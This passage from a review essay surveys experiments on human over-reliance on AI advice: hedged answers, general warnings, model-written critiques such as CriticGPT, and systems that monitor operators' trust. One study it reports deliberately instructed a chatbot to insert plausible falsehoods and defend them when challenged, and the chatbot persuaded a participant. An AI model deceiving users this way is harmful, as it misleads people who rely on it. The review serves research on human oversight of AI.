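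| Study | What people knew that the machine did not | How they could check its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Little beyond general knowledge | By judging the same facts |
| Marusich and colleagues | Little beyond general knowledge | By judging the same facts |
| Fregosi and colleagues | Nothing extra, but they could reason for themselves | By solving the puzzle |
| Nizri and colleagues, rain | Nothing | They couldn't |
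| Nizri and colleagues, loans | Little beyond general knowledge | By judging the borrower's details |
| Li and Steyvers | Nothing | They couldn't |
| Gor and colleagues | Facts that the AI agents sometimes lacked | By discussing the question and comparing two AI answers |
| Lester and colleagues | Professional experience | By comparing the two images |

When people have no knowledge of their own to add, they can learn from a low score that the machine may be wrong, but they still have no better answer. This probably explains why Zhang's participants could adjust their trust but not make better decisions. The quiz players clearly benefited from their own knowledge and were right in 92.4% of the decisions they based on it.

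The pharmacists had the most direct way to check, since both images were in front of them. But they had to examine every bottle anyway, so the histogram was of little use for deciding where to look. A benefits officer can phone an applicant or request a bank statement, and so get information the tool lacks, but has time to do this for only a few files. A score could help the officer choose those files, much as Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-4o's confidence to select statements for people to judge. None of the experiments in the table gave people a limited number of checks and let them choose which cases to use them on.

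## Experiments in which a language model voices doubt or lists faults

A benefits officer who sees a confidence score of 62% knows that the tool may be wrong, but not what to check. A language model can be more specific because it writes in sentences. It can begin an answer with "I'm not sure, but...", colour the words it was least certain of, or list possible faults in a finished piece of work.

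### Doubt in the wording of an answer

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Sunnie Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave eight yes-or-no medical questions to 404 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. (A different Kim analysed pharmacists' trust.) The questions were too obscure for most people to answer from memory, but participants could look up anything. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with links to sources. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

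One of these three groups saw the answers with no expression of doubt. In the second group, half the answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

Participants gave the same answer as the AI 80.9% of the time when it never hedged, 74.8% when it hedged in the first person and 77.6% when it hedged impersonally. Their accuracy was 63.9%, 72.8% and 67.9%, respectively. Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference.

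Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so these hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. As a flag for errors, they had a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of about 50% each, so their d′ was 0. The experiment shows how people respond to a hedge, but not how well they would do with a model that hedged the answers most likely to be wrong.

An exploratory analysis that separates the questions by whether the AI was right helps explain why a random flag raised accuracy by nine points. The table shows the estimated share of correct final answers.

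| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92–93% | 44% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83% | 48% |

People who sometimes saw "I'm not sure" also did better on wrong answers that had no hedge, getting 44% of those questions right compared with 33% for people whose AI never hedged. The impersonal phrase had no such effect. Participants' explanations for the doubt suggest why. About 21% of the first-person group attributed it to limitations of the AI, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. Believing that the AI is limited gives people a reason to doubt all its answers, not only the one it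 hedged.

The impersonal phrase reduced agreement with hedged answers by about 14 points compared with unhedged ones, whereas the first-person phrase reduced it by only 6. People who saw the impersonal phrase also agreed with unhedged answers slightly more often than people whose AI never hedged. That difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if people took a missing hedge as a sign that the answer was safe to accept.

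The hedges also made people reject correct answers. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 12 when the AI was right. Impersonal hedges placed at random would therefore help only if more than about 43% of the answers were wrong, an error rate few organisations would accept. A model that hedged mainly when it was wrong would avoid most of this loss of accuracy.

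First-person hedging could also lose a developer users. People who saw it rated their intention to use the system at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges and 3.36 for those who saw impersonal ones. Kim and colleagues warn that first-person wording may strengthen whatever message it carries, so a model that wrote "I'm certain" could increase over-reliance.

### The same words in different languages

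According to earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, language models rarely say how sure they are unless asked, and people rely on a plain statement even more than on one that stresses its certainty. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) therefore prompted three models to include a phrase of certainty or doubt with every answer. The models answered 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages.

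OpenAI's GPT-4o was somewhat more likely to be right when it used strongly confident wording. Its strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin, compared with 19% and 24% of all its answers in those languages. With Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the wording was nearly useless as a guide to accuracy. Its strongly worded English answers were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 33% of its answers overall.

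Rathi and colleagues report that this kind of overconfidence was worse in every other language than in English. Much of the difference comes from how accurate the models were in each language. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was wrong in 77% of its German answers, both overall and when strongly worded, which is about as often as someone guessing among four options.

The researchers then tested how people interpret the phrases. They recruited 45 people fluent in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Each person saw 60 difficult geography questions, half in each language. Each question came with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and the person chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer.

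Participants relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. The same participants also relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a hedge in Japanese may be a weaker sign of doubt. GPT-4o followed this convention, using weak phrases in 59% of its Japanese answers and about 4% of its English ones. A developer who translates "I'm not sure, but" into Japanese may therefore give users a weaker warning than tests in English would suggest.

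Rathi and colleagues estimated the overall danger by multiplying the rate at which people relied on strong wording by the rate at which strongly worded answers were wrong. For GPT-4o the result was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. This calculation assumes that people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. The participants never saw the answers themselves, so they could not notice an implausible one. Real users sometimes would, so the true figures are probably lower.

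### Warnings about the system as a whole

A developer who can't get a model to hedge in the right places can still give people a general warning. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) say that notices that chatbots can make mistakes are everywhere on the major platforms, but that users often accept wrong answers anyway. Like Skitka's "Verify" prompt, such a notice appears whether the output is right or wrong.

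Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments with a simulated diagnostic aid rather than a language model. In the first, 175 students classified 60 images of tissue as diseased or healthy by judging whether there were more dark or light cells. The task was easy enough to do well without the aid. The aid labelled 50 images correctly and mislabelled the other ten, in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light.

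Before starting, one group read that 20% of the aid's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The uninformed group made the most mistakes on the ten images, and its error rate rose from the first five to the last five. The other two groups stayed about as careful as they were at the start. On the last five images, the group told that 20% of recommendations were wrong made significantly fewer mistakes than the uninformed group.

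Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise a system's errors than its accuracy. Their first experiment doesn't show this, because the two informed groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.997 for the last five images). It is equally possible that either statement reminds people that the aid can fail. The earlier studies they cite had mixed results. Lacson and colleagues found in 2005 that people used a diagnostic aid differently when told it was "80% correct" than when told it was "20% incorrect", while Kim and Song found that both statements made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations, with no difference between the two.

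The students' estimates of the aid's accuracy also show the limits of a general warning. The uninformed group guessed that 22% of the recommendations were wrong, closer to the true 17% than either informed group's guess, but they followed the wrong recommendations most often. Like the pilots who knew only their icing aid's overall reliability, these students knew roughly how often their aid was wrong but couldn't tell when it was.

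After the 60 images, the students classified 25 more without the aid. Vicente and Matute had found earlier that people keep repeating a biased aid's mistakes after it is gone. The three groups did not differ clearly on these 25, so the warnings had no demonstrable lasting effect. The second experiment, with 198 participants, used a broader message that AI can make errors and be biased. The message reduced the tendency to adopt the aid's bias.

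The third experiment, with 243 participants, added a group that worked without the aid from the start. The warning again gave some protection, but people who had the aid still made more errors than people who worked alone. Training had given Skitka's students a similar partial benefit.

Participants could do the task well alone, so the aid could add little except errors. The result therefore does not show that people are always better off without the machine. The gap was smaller in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where the AI was wrong half the time. Participants there scored 74.2% alone and 72.8% with hedged advice, and the researchers did not test whether that difference was more than chance.

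Compared with people who had no AI, those who saw answers without hedges did about 11 points better when the AI was right and 32 points worse when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, it would have to be right about 75% of the time for them to benefit, by a rough calculation from these figures. With first-person hedges, the gain was about 12 points and the loss about 17, so the break-even accuracy falls to about 58%. A warning can therefore make a harmful tool useful, or a useful one better, even if warned users do worse than unaided ones in a particular test.

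None of these experiments compared a general warning with a flag on particular outputs. The random first-person hedges came close to combining the two, since they appeared on particular answers but also made people more careful with the other answers.

### Marks on words and on steps of an argument

A single answer from a language model may contain ten claims, nine of them true. A hedge at the top applies to all ten. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether people do better when they can see where the doubt lies. They used the same kind of medical questions as Kim and colleagues, with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. The 192 participants came from Prolific, and nearly all had a university degree. One group saw only the answers, and the other three each saw one of these displays:

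- **Whole answer.** A bar showed the model's own estimate, as a percentage, of how uncertain it was.
- **Steps.** A diagram showed the main claim connected to arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty percentage.
- **Words.** A red background marked the words to which the model had assigned a low probability as it wrote. Readers could adjust how uncertain a word had to be before it was marked.

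The table shows the average results.

| Display | Same answer as the AI | Correct | Clicked a link | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 55.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | no clear change | 4.09 |
| Steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | 31.8% | 3.96 |
| Words | 73.0% | 64.8% | no clear change | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people more accurate. Marking individual words made them agree with the AI more often, although a warning is meant to make them agree less. Half the AI's answers were right, so higher agreement with no gain in accuracy means that participants accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

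Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks give readers "local reassurance". This is plausible because the colour reflects a word's probability, which measures how predictable the word was, not whether the claim is true. Suppose a model writes "this drug is safe during pregnancy" about a drug that isn't. Every word in that sentence could be highly predictable, while the correct but rare name of a disease in the next sentence turns red. A reader who checks the red word and finds it correct may then trust the unmarked sentence. The experiment did not test this explanation. In their comments, some participants described the marks as a guide to what to verify, and others as visual noise.

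The diagram of steps reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it clicked on a source for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also reported relying on the AI's answer more often. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues infer that people studied the diagram instead of looking elsewhere. But the diagram also rearranged the answer into arguments for and against. This may have looked like a finished review of the evidence, regardless of the percentages attached to it.

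Participants who checked less were not clearly less accurate, so the effect may not have been harmful. Checking may have been of little use with these questions. One participant reported verifying everything carefully through web searches and got half the answers right, no better than guessing. Less checking would matter more in the benefits office, where a bank statement can show whether the tool has the right income. An officer who read a neat diagram of the case instead of opening the statement would miss the one piece of evidence that didn't come from the tool.

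The results also need some caution because word marks came from the model's probabilities, while the other two displays used percentages that the model stated. The experiment therefore compares three complete designs, and word marks might have been useful with a better estimate of uncertainty. With 48 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a difference in accuracy of several points, and with so many outcomes tested, one or two of the significant differences could be due to chance.

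Participants' scepticism may also help explain why the displays helped less than "I'm not sure" had in the earlier experiment, since a warning has less over-reliance to correct among people who already doubt the system. Without any flag, they agreed with the AI 67% of the time, compared with 81% for Kim's participants in 2023. Many said they already knew chatbots make things up. The answers and the participants differed between the two experiments, so public opinion may have changed less than these figures suggest.

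### Lists of possible faults

A written critique can show the operator what to check. If a model writes "The income on this form is last year's," a benefits officer can test that claim by opening one document. Judging a specific objection is often easier than finding the fault in the first place.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether critiques written by a language model help people evaluate a model's work. They trained a language model to write summaries of particular aspects of a text and to criticise summaries. They then asked paid evaluators to find as many faults as they could in a set of summaries. Some evaluators worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt, edit or ignore them.

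Evaluators given the critiques reported about 50% more faults than those working alone and took about as long, apart from the time needed to write down the extra faults. The number of minor faults reported rose most, but the number of serious faults rose too. Evaluators found something wrong with 54% of the model's own summaries when working alone and 78% when given critiques.

More reported faults could just mean that people accepted bad critiques. To check, Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a hidden flaw that the writer recorded. Evaluators found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. This is strong evidence that the critiques helped, since only finding the recorded flaw counted.

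The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each reported fault was valid. They accepted 73% of the faults that evaluators reported without help and 71% of those reported with help. Evaluators reported more faults when they had help. The published averages imply the following totals for 100 misleading summaries.

| Evaluators | Valid faults | Invalid faults | Hidden flaws found |
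|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 62 | about 23 | 27 |
| With the model's critiques | 96 | about 39 | 45 |

Someone acting on these reports would get 34 more valid objections and about 16 more invalid ones. That seems worthwhile if an invalid objection takes only a few minutes to deal with, but less so if each objection delays a payment. The ratio of valid to invalid objections would also be worse with better work, because every summary here had a hidden flaw. Any objection to a faultless summary would be invalid, and this model always produced critiques for the evaluators to consider.

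The evaluators reworded only 15% of the critiques they adopted, perhaps because the critiques were good or because the evaluators accepted them too easily. The share of faults judged valid stayed nearly constant, which suggests that the evaluators were not accepting critiques indiscriminately. However, the people judging validity had written the summaries and may have been reluctant to admit mistakes they had not planned.

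### Real bugs and invented ones

OpenAI tried the same idea on computer code two years later. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into that code, then compared the model's critiques with those of other programmers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

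CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the programmers who reviewed the code. If anything, the test was hard on the models, because the programmers who inserted the bugs had been told to choose ones that a model missed at least once in three attempts. McAleese and colleagues say the reviewers scored lower mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know particular software libraries well enough. They add that some people could surely do better than the models.

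The researchers also used code in which ChatGPT had made real errors. On these examples, evaluators preferred the model's critique to the human one 63% of the time. But a person had already spotted each error, so the sample left out any that people had missed.

The models invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than the programmers did. CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still describe the rate as quite high. A programmer who acts on an invented bug may "correct" code that worked, which is the same kind of harm as when an operator overturns a correct recommendation because of a false flag.

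They could adjust this by changing how many passages the critic commented on. The program generated several possible critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

quality score + *m* × number of passages criticised,

where the quality score came from a second model trained to predict human ratings. A larger *m* favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and contain more invented ones. It works like a lower threshold for an alarm. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting was best, because that would depend on what people did with the critiques afterwards.

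Combining the model with a person improved the trade-off. Programmers who started from CriticGPT's list wrote much more complete critiques than programmers working alone. Their critiques contained fewer invented or trivial complaints than the model's own, but more than those of programmers without help. The programmers evidently caught some of the model's false objections and left others in.

The programmers mostly kept or deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. This makes reviewers useful for filtering the model's comments, but it could also lead to omission errors if a reviewer given a list of four problems stops looking for a fifth. An experimenter could measure this by taking bugs that the model missed and comparing how many of them reviewers find with and without the model's list. The eye-tracking study of mammography made that kind of comparison for cancers that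 the AI had missed.

McAleese and colleagues also used CriticGPT to re-examine answers, mostly unrelated to code, that one evaluator had rated "flawless". Whenever the model reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second evaluators who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

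The difference between 24% and 6% combines two effects. The critic selected answers that were more likely to be bad, and its critiques also showed reviewers what was wrong with them. Some reviewers may have accepted an objection they should have dismissed. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed reviewers to examine the selected answers without the critiques.

Even taken at face value, the result means that about three in four of the critic's reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating. Some of those reports will have described minor faults, and others will have been false. Current models may do better, though most of the faults that Claude Opus 4.6 reported in Song's test also matched no planted error. False reports matter less when a person can dismiss them quickly. An officer can compare an income figure with a tax record in seconds, but a programmer may need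 an hour to confirm that a supposed security flaw can't be exploited.

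## Experiments in which the system monitors the operator

The confidence scores, hedges and critiques described so far are all based on the machine's output, but a system can also warn operators based on their own behaviour. For example, the benefits tool might alert an officer who has accepted 40 recommendations in a row without opening a file.

Accepting 40 in a row could be sensible if the tool is better at the job than the officer. To tell over-reliance from good judgement, a monitor needs an estimate of how often the tool and the officer would each be right, as well as a record of what the officer did.

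### Inferring over-trust from choices

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, designed a warning for people who repeatedly choose between doing a task by hand and leaving it to a machine. Their method compares four probabilities:

- *P*(auto), the chance that the machine does the task correctly;
- *P*(man), the chance that the person does it correctly;
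- *P*(trust), the person's own estimate of *P*(auto);
- *P̂*(man), the person's own estimate of *P*(man).

A person over-trusts the machine when

*P*(trust) > *P̂*(man) and *P*(man) > *P*(auto).

In other words, the person expects the machine to do better but would really do better alone. Under-trust reverses both inequalities.

Okamura and Yamada can't observe the first inequality directly, so they infer it from the person's choice, since someone who picks the machine presumably expects it to do better. The second has to be estimated from other evidence, such as past tests of the machine and the person. The warning appears when a person picks the machine although manual work would be better, and has made the same mistake in at least one of the two previous tasks.

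In a test of the method, participants steered a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes at a series of checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they chose "Auto", which gave them the drone's answer, or "Manual", which gave them a photograph to judge. The instructions gave average manual accuracy as 75%. The drone was right 90% of the time until a thunderstorm began after the sixth checkpoint, when its accuracy fell to 50%. An on-screen gauge always showed the drone's current reliability, but participants never learned whether an inspection had been correct.

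During the storm, pressing "Auto" counted towards over-trust. Four groups received a cue when the rule detected over-trust, and a fifth group received none. Of the 194 participants, 78 flew off course and ran out of time. The table shows how the remaining 116 performed at checkpoints 10 to 15, where the storm continued and the cues could appear.

| Cue | People | Chose manual | d′ | Correct inspections |
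|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 18 | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 29 | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 19 | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

Only the written sentence did clearly better than no cue, both in how often people chose manual and in d′. Okamura and Yamada suggest that it worked because the word "choice" pointed people to what they could do differently, while the other cues only signalled that something was wrong.

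The differences in correct inspections could be due to chance, but the 72% is close to the 74% expected from the change in behaviour. Participants were right in about 88% of their manual inspections at this stage, so someone who chose manual inspection 63% of the time should be right in about 74% of cases, compared with 58% for someone who chose it 22% of the time. The experiment was probably too small to confirm a gain of this size.

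People without a cue could see the gauge and the darkened screen and hear thunder, but still relied on the drone for most inspections. Okamura and Yamada conclude that a cue timed to the person's behaviour can succeed where a continuous display fails. But their experiment can't establish that the timing mattered, because people learned from the sentence, and not from the gauge, that their choice was doubtful, and no group saw the same sentence at random or at every checkpoint.

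The researchers also controlled the weather in the experiment, so they knew when manual inspection was better and could build that into the rule. A benefits office would have to estimate when manual review is better for each officer and each type of application. Mistakes in those estimates would cause false alarms, which the drone experiment was designed to avoid.

Even a correct estimate wouldn't show why someone chose automatic inspection. The researchers expected a manual inspection to take 15 seconds, an automatic one 10, and the flight between checkpoints another 10. Inspecting all 22 required checkpoints by hand would therefore take 550 seconds, but participants had only 510. Some may have pressed "Auto" to finish on time, without overestimating the drone's accuracy. Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that people use automation for reasons other than accuracy, and propose multiplying *P*(man)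 by a number reflecting how willing the person is to do the work.

The second experiment in Okamura and Yamada's *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (2020) used the written cue against under-trust as well as over-trust. The weather changed after every eight checkpoints, and the cue could appear after a participant chose "Auto" in a storm or "Manual" in good weather. Seventy people took part.

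Among people who began in good weather, those with the cue chose manual for 50% of inspections in the following storm, compared with 28% for those without it. Among people who began in a storm, those with the cue chose manual for 22% of inspections once the weather cleared, compared with 32% for those without it. The evidence that the cue corrects under-trust is weak, because this second difference is small for groups of 14 and 21 people and the researchers tested changes within each group instead of comparing the groups directly.

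When the storm returned for this second set of people, those without the cue also raised their manual inspections, to 63%, so the cue may mainly help people adjust sooner.

### Predicting whether a cue would help

A rule that counts recent bad choices ignores what people have learned about the machine. Someone who has watched an AI fail on one kind of image may already distrust it on similar images and need no warning. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, therefore built Pred-RC, which predicts the effect of a cue before deciding whether to show it:

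1. A model predicts the probability that the person will give the next task to the AI without a cue, *r*(without).
2. The same model predicts that probability with a cue, *r*(with).
3. Pred-RC compares both predictions with *p*, the AI's chance of success on the task.
4. It shows the cue if doing so would bring the person's reliance sufficiently closer to *p*:

|*r*(without) − *p*| − |*r*(with) − *p*| > threshold.

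(The inequality in the published formula points the other way, but the accompanying explanation describes this rule.)

Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of reading an image correctly, and the person has a 70% chance of handing the image to the AI without a cue and a 30% chance with one. The cue would shrink the gap between the AI's chance and the person's from 60 points to 20, so Pred-RC would show it. If the person had only a 15% chance of handing the image over without a cue, a cue could shrink the gap by at most five points, and Pred-RC would not show one if its threshold were ten points.

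Pred-RC's goal of matching reliance to the AI's chance of success is questionable because it leaves out the person's own ability, which Okamura and Yamada's rule includes. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the person 95%, the person should never hand over the task, but Pred-RC's target would be handing it over 70% of the time. The omission matters less when the AI is almost certain to succeed or fail, as it was on most images in Fukuchi and Yamada's experiment.

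Those images were CAPTCHAs, the distorted characters that websites use to keep out automated programs. For each of 60 images, participants either typed the characters themselves or let an AI read them. The AI read one style of image with 90% accuracy and another with 60% accuracy, and it failed completely on two others. The cue was the AI's confidence in its reading.

Fukuchi and Yamada first trained the model on choices collected from 151 people who saw cues at random. It correctly predicted whether someone would use the AI up to 81.6% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how well it recognises a mistake. The figure would also be easier to interpret alongside the accuracy of a simple guess, such as always predicting each person's more common choice.

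Another 52 people then worked with Pred-RC. In the group with randomly timed cues, decisions about when to use the AI got worse as the number of cues fell. With Pred-RC, reducing the number of cues did not worsen decisions as much. This is better evidence that timing matters than the drone experiment, although the researchers compared the 52 people with the earlier participants instead of randomly assigning everyone to a group.

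In one successful run, Pred-RC showed high confidence on the first image and showed no score for the next three, all of which the AI could read. It then showed low confidence on two images that the AI could not read. The person made the right choice all six times. Someone who saw every confidence score might have chosen just as well, so the benefit in cases like this is fewer interruptions.

### Changing the help when trust is high or low

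A monitor could also change what the AI tells people based on how much they trust the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust*. After every question, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, so the researchers did not have to infer trust from behaviour.

Some participants answered school science questions, and others, recruited as medical doctors, diagnosed written cases. Everyone answered 30 questions, each once before seeing a simulated AI's answer and confidence and once after. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

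If trust fell below 5, the AI added a short explanation supporting its answer. If trust rose above 8, it added one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. Each addition improved decisions when it was used this way, on both the science questions and the diagnoses. Showing the same explanations on every question helped less and sometimes made decisions worse, perhaps because people saw more misleading explanations or stopped reading them.

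When trust was high, a ten-second pause with no added text also reduced over-reliance. When trust was low, a message claiming that the AI was thinking did not help. The message was false, since the AI did no extra work during the delay.

Srinivasan and Thomason then replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, for the science questions. Thirty people saw its answers with no adjustment, and 30 saw explanations that depended on their trust. The results below cover questions where the person and the model initially disagreed.

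| Trust before the question | Measure | No adjustment | Adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Under-reliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Over-reliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Correct final answers | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These large differences may partly reflect who remained in each category. An explanation that restores a mildly sceptical person's trust also removes that person's later answers from the low-trust results. The people left may differ from the low-trust people who received no explanations. In an earlier test with the simulated AI, Srinivasan and Thomason also compared the groups across all disagreements, whatever the level of trust. The group with both kinds of explanation was still the most accurate, which suggests that this selection does not account for the whole effect.

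Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that a trust rating as high as 9 may be reasonable for an AI that outperforms its user. If that AI then presents arguments against its own correct answers, it could make the user's decisions worse.

An office could not ask its staff to rate their trust after every file, so the researchers tried to estimate trust from the record of each session. One estimate rises when the AI is right and falls when it is wrong, with recent answers counting most:

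*τ*(now) = *r* × (+1 if the AI was right, −1 if it was wrong) + (1 − *r*) × *τ*(before).

Here *τ* is estimated trust on a scale from −1 to 1, and *r* sets how quickly it changes. If *r* is 0.3, a correct answer raises the estimate from 0 to 0.3, and a wrong answer after that lowers it to −0.09.

They tried five methods on 30 new sessions. The estimates had correlations of 0.25 to 0.51 with the trust that people reported. To measure how well each method picked out moments of very high or very low trust, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines the hit rate with precision:

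F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate).

No method scored above 0.50, which is the score of a detector that misses half of the low-trust moments and is wrong in half of its alerts. The improvements in the table came from people's own ratings, and interventions based on the methods' estimates would often come at the wrong time. The better estimates also require data on whether each AI answer was correct, which a benefits office seldom gets promptly.

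### Signs of over-reliance in mouse and keyboard records

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance that can be detected as a person works, without an answer key. They recorded how 77 people clicked, scrolled, typed and copied text while using a chatbot based on GPT-4. Participants ranked equipment for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to include plausible false information and to defend it if challenged.

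For the article and the trip, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the person's final work. For the rankings, it depended on how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it. Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, each 10 to 60 seconds long, and the researchers looked for groups that came mainly from people with high or low scores.

In the trip-planning task, people who over-relied typically copied and pasted five or six times in a minute, often whole paragraphs. Others did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. When ranking equipment, people who over-relied returned to the chatbot for each item, while others read its answer once and then completed several rankings on their own. People who read the task carefully at the start tended to over-rely less.

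Doubt did not always protect people from over-relying on the chatbot. Among nine participants with high over-reliance, one pattern was a long pause followed by a question to the chatbot, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One person discussed the disagreement with the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me". An officer who asks the benefits tool to justify its recommendation could be convinced in the same way, because the tool's answer is not an independent check.

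Liu and colleagues consider their data insufficient to build a working detector. They kept only groups of activity whose scores were similar in the training and test data, so establishing a detector's accuracy would require new data. The signs were also task-specific.

Copying whole paragraphs is also partly the outcome being measured, because someone who pastes a paragraph containing three planted errors keeps all three unless they edit it. The behaviour shows reliance, and it is over-reliance only because the researchers made the chatbot wrong. With an accurate chatbot, the same person would have finished quickly with a good itinerary. Liu and colleagues propose using the patterns to trigger help, such as highlighting names and numbers in pasted text for people to check, but they did not test any of these interventions.

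### Advice that appears only on disagreement

A much simpler monitor compares the person's answer with the machine's and alerts the person only when the two differ. It needs no estimate of trust, but the person has to answer first. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* with people who judged whether two photographs showed the same man.

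Each of 86 participants judged 40 pairs of photographs without advice, 40 with an AI's answer beside the photographs, and 40 under a disagreement rule, in which they saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs and could then change their minds. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs. The published percentages correspond to the following counts for the disagreement rule.

| What happened | AI right | AI wrong |
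|---|---|---|
| Person agreed with the AI, so no advice appeared | 2,844 | 66 |
| Person disagreed and kept the first answer | 138 | 161 |
| Person disagreed and switched to the AI's answer | 200 | 31 |
| **Total** | **3,182** | **258** |

Participants resisted automation bias in 161 of 192 cases (84%), keeping a right answer when wrong advice contradicted it. But they also kept 138 of the 338 wrong answers (41%) that the AI correctly contradicted. The benefit and harm nearly cancelled out. Participants reached 93.2% accuracy, and would have matched the AI's 92.5% if they had always switched to its answer.

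Disagreement worked well as a flag for errors in the person's first answer. It flagged 84% of wrong first answers and 6% of right ones, and 64% of the flagged answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from about 88% for first answers to 93% for final ones.

Kokje and colleagues still found no significant difference between this and showing the AI's answer beside the photographs from the start, which gave an accuracy of about 92%. When the AI was wrong, people did significantly worse under the disagreement rule, ending with the wrong answer in about 38% of cases, compared with 28% when they saw the AI's answer from the start. For 66 of the 97 wrong answers that make up this 38%, the person had independently made the same mistake as the AI, so no warning appeared and the person moved on to the next pair.

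Any flag of this kind will miss those shared mistakes. If an officer and the benefits tool both overlook the same dependent child, they agree, so no flag appears. The results for wrong advice also come from only three pairs per participant in each arrangement, so the exact percentages may depend on a few difficult faces.

Kokje and colleagues also let 80 other participants request the AI's answer. They requested it for 27% of pairs and followed the advice more often than when it appeared automatically. Overall accuracy did not change. People asked when they were unsure, which is when they were least able to recognise bad advice.

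### Showing people their own patterns

All these interventions concern the person's current task. A system could instead show people how they have been using its advice over a longer period. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes a text editor that comes close to this. As a person writes, bars beside the draft rise and fall to show how similar it is to AI text they have consulted.

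In the main experiment, with 47 people, seeing an AI's suggestion made participants' writing more like the suggestion in vocabulary, structure and tone. Most of those who used the suggestion said it gave them direction, and fewer mentioned taking its wording. The editor was meant to make such influence easier to notice.

Only four students tried the editor. One worked to push the bars down, but another concluded, "I could rely more on it". Feedback about reliance can therefore increase it, which may be appropriate if the person was using too little help. Welzel and Vincent did not measure whether the editor improved anyone's writing. The bars measured similarity to AI text, which is not an error, so they could not show whether writers had relied on the AI too much.

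People may accept criticism of a pattern more easily if it doesn't seem to be their own. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024), participants made judgements that irrelevant characteristics such as race, gender or age could influence. They saw more bias in the decisions of an algorithm trained on their judgements than in their own decisions, even when the two sets were identical. They saw about as much bias in other people's decisions as in the algorithm's, and less only in their own.

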